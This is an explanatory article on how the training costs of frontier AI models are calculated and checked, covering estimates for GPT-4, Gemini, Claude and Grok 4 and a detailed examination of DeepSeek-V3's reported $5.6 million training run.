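# Frontier AI training costs: how cheap-training claims are made, checked and acted on

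## What counts as training cost and how it is calculated

The training cost of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the money a developer spends to produce it, mostly on computation. Developers sometimes publish a figure, but more often outsiders estimate one from the size of the model, the amount of text it was trained on and the price of the chips. Investors use these figures to judge how far one company is ahead of another, and governments use them to judge whether US export controls work. These controls limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Published costs range from a few million dollars to several hundred million, partly because people count different things as training cost.

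### Basic terms

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the model predicts text well. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text. The result is called the base model. In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes reinforcement learning as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

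Several released models can share one base model, so the published cost of a new version may cover only post-training and exclude the earlier cost of training the base model.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so outsiders can count them and check part of a cost claim. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer reach some of the stronger model's ability without paying the full cost of discovering how. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. An earlier report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, combined algorithmic progress with better hardware. Based on the trends of the time, it projected that the cost of training a model to any given level would fall by a factor of roughly 1,000 within five years,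 or about fourfold a year. On that trend, a developer who matches a two-year-old model at a sixteenth of the price has only kept pace.

### Three cost boundaries

The final training run is the computation that produces the released model, excluding the experiments before it. People who quote "the cost of training" a model usually mean the cost of this run, but definitions of what it includes differ. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Wu (2026) for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, includes both pretraining and post-training. It counts a base model once if the company also released a fine-tuned version of it. Epoch AI's database of models, by contrast, lists fine-tuning in a separate column.

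R&D compute is all the computing a developer uses to create models, including experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that other models generate), models the company never releases, and final runs. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier, Rahman and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run. Using company accounts, Denain and Wu later found that final runs were a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies they examined, which suggests higher multiples, at least in money.

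A company's total costs are much larger still. They include the chips it owns, the buildings that house them, staff, data, and inference, which is the computing that answers users' requests. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of Anthropic's projections that the company's expenses were about $9.7 billion in 2025. R&D compute accounted for $4.1 billion, inference for $2.7 billion, and staff and everything else for the rest. Spending is also growing quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

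Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models they studied in depth. Figures for the final training run alone exclude these staff costs. The study's totals omit the cost of buying training data and the cost of the data centre that houses the training cluster.

Comparing the cost of one company's final training run with another company's budget is misleading. A final run costing $160 million looks about 60 times cheaper than Anthropic's 2025 expenses, but one company could have both costs in the same year.

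### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training compute is the total number of them in a run. For most language models a short rule gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, explains the factor of six. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass uses about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, uses about twice as much, bringing the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, each repetition adds to the total.

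The difference between active and total parameters matters for mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. Using the full trillion in the formula overstates the compute twentyfold.

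Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about six times 500 billion times 33 trillion, which is 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or nearly 10^26. That is close to the scale of current leading models. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification from the company that this includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same thread that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

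If the number of parameters or training tokens is secret, an estimator can calculate training compute from chip time instead. OpenAI said that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumed that the chips achieved 30% of that peak, which gives a total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. It prefers to count operations when it can, because the chip-time method usually requires a guess about what share of their peak speed the chips achieved.

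When neither kind of information is available, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores, by comparing the model with others whose compute is public. These estimates can't be used to judge efficiency, because they assume the developer was about as efficient as its peers. Epoch AI warns users to exclude them from any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores. Estimates in the database are also uncertain by a factor of three either way for the entries Epoch AI is most confident in, and by a factor of 31 for speculative ones.

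### From operations to GPU-hours

Developers train on GPUs, graphics processing units, or on similar specialised chips. A GPU-hour is one such chip in use for one hour. To turn compute into GPU-hours, divide by the number of operations a chip really performs in an hour:

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation, or MFU, is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI says 30% to 50% is typical for large runs. Denain and Wu use 15% to 35% because they were studying Chinese companies and assumed they used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but, according to Denain and Wu, worse memory and interconnect bandwidth.

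A GPU with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second performs about 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at 35% utilisation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 80 million GPU-hours, or 90 days on about 37,000 GPUs.

Two technical choices can substantially change the number of GPU-hours a run needs. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raises the same chip's peak speed, to 1.513 × 10^15 operations per second on Denain and Wu's figures, and at equal utilisation cuts the hours by about a third. Reinforcement learning increases the hours because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which uses the chips poorly. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If a fifth of the 10^26 operations went on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would need about 120 million GPU-hours, or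 50% more.

### From GPU-hours to dollars

The last step is a multiplication:

cost = GPU-hours × hourly price

At $2 an hour, 80 million GPU-hours cost about $160 million. Denain and Wu assume a price between $1.50 and $3. Across that range, and across their range for utilisation, the same run costs the following, in millions of dollars:

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | $1.50 an hour | $2 an hour | $3 an hour |
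|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 million | 120 | 160 | 241 |
| 25% | 112 million | 169 | 225 | 337 |
| 15% | 187 million | 281 | 374 | 562 |

The compute is identical in every cell, so even an exact count of the operations used to train a model doesn't establish whether it cost $120 million or $560 million. If the developer publishes GPU-hours, utilisation is no longer in doubt and only the price per GPU-hour is open to dispute.

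The estimate also depends on the rental price of GPUs, which changes over time. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That increase raises the cost of the same run at 35% utilisation from $136 million to $189 million. List prices are higher. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that compares cloud prices, found H100s in October 2026 at $3.99 an hour from Lambda and $6.88 on demand from Amazon. At Amazon's rate, the run would cost about $550 million. Large developers seldom pay such rates. SemiAnalysis notes that most rentals are privately negotiated contracts, often for a year or more, and that public list prices can lag well behind contract prices. An estimate that applies a list price to a very large run is therefore probably too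 high.

### Rented chips and owned chips

Many developers own their chips, or have private deals with a cloud company, so no market rent appears in their accounts. The alternative is to amortise, that is, to spread the purchase price over the chips' working life and charge the run for the part it uses up. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives the simplest version:

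hardware cost = (training time ÷ working life) × number of chips × price per chip

If each of the 37,000 chips costs $40,000, a figure chosen for illustration that includes its share of the server and network, buying them all costs about $1.5 billion. The 90-day run uses only part of the chips' working life, so only part of that price counts toward its cost. The run's share is about $183 million if the chips last two years, as Epoch AI assumed in 2023, and about $61 million if they last six. Neither figure includes electricity.

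The assumed life of a chip can change the calculated cost threefold, and people disagree about how long it should be. SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts used to criticise cloud companies for spreading chip costs over six years, because they expected newer chips to make old ones worthless soon. By early 2026 some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before, which favours the longer life. Cottier and colleagues avoid choosing a fixed life by assuming that a chip loses value as fast as newer hardware improves, so that after one year it is worth about 72% of its purchase price. They then count the value lost during a training run as part of the run's cost.

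The gap between these methods is large. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, against $800 million to buy the hardware. They also found that estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on amortisation. A rental price has to cover the owner's electricity, maintenance and profit, which is why Epoch AI treated it as an upper bound. That bound is only rough, because in the example above, owning hardware with a two-year life costs more than renting it at $2.

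The amortised cost is useful for judging whether a model can earn back its cost. The purchase price is a better guide to who can enter the business, because a newcomer that can't rent chips needs the $1.5 billion before it can start training.

### What people infer from a low figure

Training cost attracts attention because more computation has generally produced better models, and Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. A strong model that cost little to train seems to break that pattern. People conclude that its developer is unusually efficient, that the developer's rivals have no lasting advantage, and that advanced chips matter less than everyone thought. Investors who accept this have a reason to sell chipmaker shares, and officials have a reason to doubt that restricting chips achieves much.

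A claim that one model was trained more efficiently than another holds only if both cost figures count the same expenses and price compute hours the same way, and if the two models are about equally capable. When each model was trained also matters, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

Denain and Wu describe how a follower can spend less because a leader spent more. Followers read the leader's publications, train on its models' outputs, or learn that something is possible and aim for it. A low cost of catching up is bad for a leader that hoped to keep its discoveries to itself, but investors can infer little from it about what the next discovery will cost or who can afford to make it.

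The conclusion about chips looks the weakest. It depends on developers buying fewer chips once each model needs less computation, but they could instead train larger models or serve more users. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate.

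## Estimates for closed models: GPT-4, Gemini and Claude

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the size of their leading models secret, and they rarely publish how many chips they used or for how long. In comparisons between a cheap model and GPT-4, Gemini or Claude, the training cost given for the closed model is therefore usually an outsider's estimate. The 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues was, as far as they knew, the most thorough attempt at such estimates.

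### The sample and the evidence

Cottier and colleagues started from Epoch AI's database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 that came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. From these they picked the models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they appeared. This left 45 frontier models in Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, and 41 in a later revision.

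For each model, the researchers needed the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run. They took these from the developer's publications or from press reports they considered credible. If they could not find the number of chips and the length of the run, they worked out chip-hours from training compute instead. They also collected 142 prices for 24 kinds of hardware, 52 for purchase and 90 for cloud rental.

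The cost estimates also depend on when training took place, because an older chip has already lost part of its value. OpenAI has said it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before release. For most other models, Cottier and colleagues counted back from the publication date, allowing 60 days for testing and writing plus the length of the training run. If they did not know the length, they assumed the median for the other models, about 33 days.

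### Three ways to cost a model

Cottier and colleagues prefer to estimate training cost as hardware amortisation plus electricity, as they do for GPT-4. The A100, Nvidia's main training chip at the time, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. They multiply that by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, which gives about $30,600 per chip. At that price, the $800 million they estimate for GPT-4's hardware would buy about 26,000 A100s.

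If GPT-4's run lasted three months, the study's depreciation rate of about 28% a year means that each chip was worth about $17,400 at the start and lost about $1,400 during the run. For 26,000 chips, that loss comes to roughly $36 million, and electricity accounts for most of the difference from the study's published total of $40 million.

For the rental approach, Cottier and colleagues normally used the historical cloud rate for a three-year commitment. Quotes they requested from cloud companies suggested that this rate was closest to what developers pay, even for shorter contracts.

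The third approach covers the whole development of a model, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. It takes more work and needs a list of the people involved, so the researchers applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Their median assumption was that total development took 2.2 times as much computation as the final training run. To estimate staff costs, they multiplied the number of listed contributors by a guess at the share of time each gave, typically 20%, and by typical pay of $330,000 a year.

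### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

The gap between rental and ownership estimates varies a lot between models. A chart reposted in Nana Bianca's *Charted* puts GPT-4 at $79 million, about twice the ownership estimate. It puts Gemini Ultra at $192 million, more than six times the $30 million ownership estimate by Cottier and colleagues. AltIndex's *AI Model Training Cost Have Skyrocketed by more than 4,300% Since 2020* gives a range of $30 million to $191 million for Gemini.

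The gap between the ownership and rental figures is so wide for Gemini Ultra because Google trains on its own chips, called TPUs, which it rents out but does not sell, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a fourth-generation TPU cost about $2,200 to manufacture and would have sold for about $12,100 if Google had priced it like a comparable GPU. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. A customer renting the same chips would also have paid for Google's profit.

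The table breaks down the development cost of both models. The amounts are approximate, calculated from the study's totals, shares and cost factors.

| Development cost, $ million | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 44 | 30 |
| Other server parts | 29 | 19 |
| Networking | 17 | 12 |
| Energy | 3–11 | 5 |
| Research staff, including equity | 45–95 | 63 |
| Total | 140–190 | 130 |

Chips and staff are the largest costs for both models, and energy is a small one. Staff make up 49% of the Gemini Ultra total, the highest share of the four models, and Cottier and colleagues suspect this is too high. Google listed 941 contributors, against 284 for GPT-4. The researchers assumed that 428 of Google's contributors gave only about 1% of their time, but the number of names may still have inflated the estimate.

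All these figures have wide error bars. The 90% range for the ownership cost of the final run is 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on TPUs. That range is $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra, so the study's estimates are too uncertain to show which of the two cost more.

### Growth and the billion-dollar forecast

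Cottier and colleagues are more confident about the growth rate than about individual costs. They found that the ownership cost of frontier models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices gave almost the same rate. An error that makes every estimate too low by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate.

From this they forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and 3.8 years of growth at 2.4-fold a year multiplies its $40 million cost by 28, to about $1.1 billion. The forecast is sensitive to the growth rate, since the same calculation gives about $560 million at 2.0-fold a year and about $2.3 billion at 2.9-fold.

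The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary of findings is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million, about half the billion-dollar forecast.

Epoch AI reached that number in two ways. It multiplied an estimated 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour, and it separately added up depreciation and electricity. Both methods gave $490 million, but they use the same estimate of GPU-hours, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is right. Epoch AI derived the hours from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Epoch AI's figures for operations and hours together imply that the chips ran at about 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, above the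 30% to 50% it considers typical. At least one of the two figures may therefore be wrong, unless xAI used 8-bit numbers for part of the training.

It is hard to tell whether growth in training costs has slowed since 2024. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, after inflation. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have raised it about 18-fold. Epoch AI (2026) now estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would mean a 65-fold rise since GPT-4. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the data cover only models with a cost estimate, so they would miss a run on which OpenAI, Google or Anthropic spent more than xAI but published nothing about it.

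### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. That is at least two and a half times the ownership estimate and somewhat above the rental estimate. He did not say what the figure covered. If it covered the whole development effort, it is consistent with the $140 million to $190 million in the table above. If it covered only the final run, the central estimates are too low, although $100 million is still within the study's error range.

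Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, as part of an argument about how costs fall over time. In a note on Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), a writer reports that Anthropic told them the next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had also cost a few tens of millions of dollars and did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. The company added that future models would be much bigger.

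At $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, $30 million pays for 15 million GPU-hours, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A successor could use four times as much compute and stay below 10^26 FLOP.

These statements are better evidence than an outside estimate, since the companies know their own bills. Their forecasts for the industry are less reliable. Cottier and colleagues cite an April 2024 interview in which Amodei expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. Two months later Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which by his account had cost a small fraction of that. Another developer may have started a billion-dollar run in 2024 without announcing it, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released a year after Sonnet, cost only half that much.

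### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic disclosed considerably more on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan published the company's pretraining loss curve in a post about how laboratories could agree to limit the pace of AI development. Kaplan was replying to a similar disclosure by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The post's passage on compute attracted attention because some US laws define frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

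*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, adds detail to the statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Many used far less, and some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier of capability. The public had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models. Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, so a training run's total compute is a poor guide to what a model can do.

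Kaplan also expects this to continue. As AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same statement on X and, according to backslashN, clarified there that the totals include post-training. The gap therefore can't be due to Anthropic counting only pretraining.

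The word "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks they could include Mythos and Fable, which rank above Opus in Anthropic's range, and probably Opus 5.5. The models below the line would then include some versions of Opus, probably 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. Anthropic has not confirmed any of this and gave no figure for any single model.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation, so most final training runs for Claude models in 2026 probably cost less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

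The disclosure is also hard to reconcile with expectations from the year before. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolated the trend and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The projection covers the whole industry and may still come true, but Anthropic was advancing the frontier partly with models that would not count towards it.

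### Why capable models look expensive

Part of the overestimate may come from inferring compute from capability, because reinforcement learning weakens the link between the two. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that Anthropic had pretrained a larger model each time.

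OpenAI's models are a stronger example. GPT-4.5 had lower pretraining loss than o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, but it scored 137 on the same index and o3 scored 149. An estimator who used capability to rank the two models' pretraining would put them in the wrong order.

Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these results don't prove that the better models were cheap to train. For the 2026 Claude models, though, Anthropic's total includes reinforcement learning and is still mostly below 10^26 FLOP.

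### How one estimator revised his figures

Nesov had published estimates for Claude before the disclosure and revised them within a day of it. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained Opus 4.x with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, at least three times the limit Anthropic has now given for most of its 2026 models. He now thinks several of his assumptions were wrong.

| Nesov's assumptions for Opus 4.x | Earlier | Revised |
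|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chip utilisation | 0.6–0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Equivalent number of H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The first two rows determine the number of training operations. With 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, the model trains on 78 trillion tokens, which comes to 3 × 10^26 operations under the usual rule of six per parameter per token. With 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, it trains on 27 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7 × 10^25 operations. Nesov's revision therefore cuts the estimate to about a quarter and puts the model just under the threshold.

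The utilisation figure matters because Nesov estimated the model's size partly from Anthropic's profit margin on serving users. If the chips run less efficiently than he assumed, each answer costs more to produce, so a smaller model fits the same margin.

The number format explains why the number of chips fell only by half while the operations fell by a factor of four, since a 16-bit operation takes about twice as much chip time as an 8-bit one. For a 90-day run at $2 per chip-hour, the estimated cost falls from about $216 million to about $108 million, so the fourfold error in operations caused only a twofold error in cost.

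Nesov applied the same correction to Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027. He had expected the run to use 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit format, and now guesses 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit format.

The revised figures are still guesses. Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its models, and Nesov looked for a plausible set of assumptions that would satisfy it, but other sets would too. Since Anthropic says many models used far less than 10^26, the true figure for Opus 4.x could be even lower.

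### How large the errors are

Few outside estimates can be compared with a developer's own figure. Cottier and colleagues found two cases for open models. Meta's training logbook for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model from a research collaboration, they inferred the cost of the final run from the project's grant and the share of the project's energy that the run used.

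| Model | Outside estimate | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $0.7 million (ownership), $1.5 million (rental) | $1.98 million |
| BLOOM | $0.8 million (ownership), $2.0 million (rental) | about $1.2 million, inferred |
| GPT-4 | $40 million (ownership), $79 million (rental) | more than $100 million, scope unclear |
| Opus 4.x | 3 × 10^26 FLOP (Nesov) | probably under 10^26 FLOP |

For the older models, the ownership estimates were too low by a third for BLOOM and by nearly two thirds for OPT-175B. The GPT-4 estimate was at least 60% too low if Altman was talking about the final run, but may not have been too low if he wasn't. Rental estimates came closer for OPT-175B and GPT-4 but were too high for BLOOM. For the recent Claude models, Anthropic says that public estimates have typically been too high, and Nesov's estimate of operations was probably at least three times too high.

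Errors by a factor of two to four are therefore normal, and estimates have been both too high and too low. The Claude correction is better supported, because Anthropic said what its figure included. It also concerns the models that people now use as the benchmark for an expensive Western system.

The cost ratio between a cheap model and an expensive one carries all of this uncertainty, even if the cheap model's cost is known exactly. If a rival spent $10 million on its final run, GPT-4 cost four times as much on the ownership estimate, eight times as much on the rental estimate and more than ten times as much on Altman's figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost perhaps $30 million, which is only three times as much.

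## DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 in late December 2024 and published the number of GPU-hours used to train it. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total was $5.576 million. People could then compare a precise figure for a Chinese model with vague or estimated figures for American ones. V3 is also the base model for R1, the reasoning model whose release in January 2025 preceded a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price.

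### How DeepSeek calculated the cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides training into three stages.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days, per trillion tokens and lasted about 55 days in total. DeepSeek then trained the model to handle longer texts, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. Post-training took the equivalent of two and a half hours on the whole cluster.

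The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek does not say what it paid. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, the same GPU-hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. Buying 2,048 chips at $40,000 each, the illustrative price used earlier for a chip with its share of the server and network, would cost about $82 million. The run's share of that would be $6.4 million if the chips last two years and $2.1 million if they last six. By either method, a few million dollars is a reasonable price for this number of GPU-hours.

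### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training of V3. It excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see how much it matters. It also excludes the cost of making the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 during post-training, since the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for that stage don't include that work.

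*DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects by a researcher who builds open models at the institute Ai2, estimates that the pretraining experiments used two to four times as much computation as DeepSeek reported for V3. At $2 per GPU-hour, that adds $11 million to $22 million. The estimate is a guess based on common practice, but the author's own work shows how much computation a reported figure can leave out. The Ai2 team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on a post-training method for the model Tülu 3, and a table like DeepSeek's would include only one of them.

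The Interconnects article calls it "deceptive" to assign a cost to a model from the market price of its final run. Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" for the same reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. This criticism applies better to people who repeated the number than to DeepSeek, which stated next to its table what the figure excludes. Interconnects later added a note acknowledging that.

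The most misleading comparison was between the cost of V3's final training run and the billions that American companies spend in total. Amodei rejected it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, pointing out that DeepSeek also had far more money and chips than it used for V3. Estimates put the company's total spending at hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

### Checking the GPU-hours

V3's published parameters number 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token then gives the compute for pretraining:

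6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing this by 2.664 million GPU-hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second. Epoch AI estimates utilisation at about 23% by comparing that speed with a peak of 1.5 × 10^15 for the H800 in 8-bit arithmetic, but that peak is for the slower, plug-in version of the chip. If 8-bit arithmetic doubles the H800's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14, as it should in theory, utilisation was about 17%.

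Either result makes under-reporting less likely. Hiding half of the GPU-hours would make a developer's utilisation look twice as high as it was, and DeepSeek's apparent utilisation is already unimpressive. If the true hours were double the published figure, utilisation would have been about 11% at best. Epoch AI thinks the real puzzle is why the run cost so much, since at 35% utilisation pretraining would have taken only 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.4 million.

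Some people doubted the compute figure because V3 performed better than they expected from a model trained with so little compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train and scored much lower on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, since the Llama model lacks several of V3's design improvements. It suspects that DeepSeek also had better data.

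DeepSeek later published its own count of 250 billion training operations per token in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). That raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the utilisation to about 25%, using Epoch AI's figure for peak speed.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) uses general formulas for language models to estimate 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which Press considers remarkably close to DeepSeek's numbers. The agreement is partly luck, because two of Press's choices push the total in opposite directions. Press counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which halves the total compared with the usual convention. Press also raises the total by wrongly assuming that DeepSeek did most of the training on passages of 32,000 tokens, a length it reached only after pretraining. The estimate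 therefore supports the figure's order of magnitude, but not its exact value.

The sceptics are right that outsiders cannot verify all of DeepSeek's account. Amodei accepts the $6 million figure for the sake of argument but notes that outsiders can check the model's size, not the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had secretly used 30 trillion tokens at the same speed, pretraining would have cost about $10.8 million. DeepSeek also had a motive to look frugal. Interconnects finds it unsurprising that a Chinese company under export controls would want to show that it can do more with less, and considers that message more motivating than boasting about a bigger cluster.

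Given these doubts, the figure could be off by perhaps a factor of two. But a final run costing $50 million or $100 million is still implausible, because DeepSeek would have had to use ten or twenty times as much data, or run its chips at close to 1% or 2% of their peak speed.

### Sparse experts

V3's biggest saving comes from its mixture-of-experts design. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 contain 256 experts that specialise in different tokens and one shared expert that processes every token. Each of these layers uses a small calculation to score the 256 experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. V3 therefore stores what it has learned in 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. A model that used all 671 billion for every token would need about 18 times as many operations.

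Such a model trains inefficiently if a few experts receive most of the tokens, because the chips holding the other experts sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underloaded. The adjustment affects which experts receive a token, but not how much weight each expert's output gets.

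The main disadvantage is that tokens have to be sent between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so most tokens had to move between chips in every layer. Epoch AI estimates that sending all the tokens to their eight experts meant moving about 10^20 bytes in total. Over the links between servers alone, this would have taken 11 days. The results then had to be sent back, and the backward pass needed the same traffic again, so communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of pretraining.

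To reduce the delay, DeepSeek limited each token to at most four servers and, within each server, used links about three times as fast as those between servers. It also wrote scheduling software that keeps the chips calculating while data is on its way. Even with these measures, utilisation was about 23%, which supports Epoch AI's view that mixture-of-experts models save less in practice than a count of operations suggests.

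### 8-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones for most of the heavy calculations. This saved memory and chip time, but less than the theoretical half, because DeepSeek kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the scoring of experts, in more precise formats.

Eight-bit numbers cover a narrow range. If DeepSeek scaled a whole table of values to fit its largest entry, a single extreme value could squeeze the rest towards zero, so it scaled small groups separately, for example 128 values at a time. DeepSeek also found that the H800 lost precision when adding up long series of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it regularly moved the running totals to a more precise format.

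Before the full run, DeepSeek tried the method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. Their training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. The $5.576 million does not include spending on trials like these, which made the final run cheaper.

### Compressed attention

Attention lets a model relate each token to earlier ones. While writing an answer, the model keeps information about every earlier token in memory to avoid recalculating it. DeepSeek compresses this information into a shorter vector. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about 9 gigabytes instead of 66.

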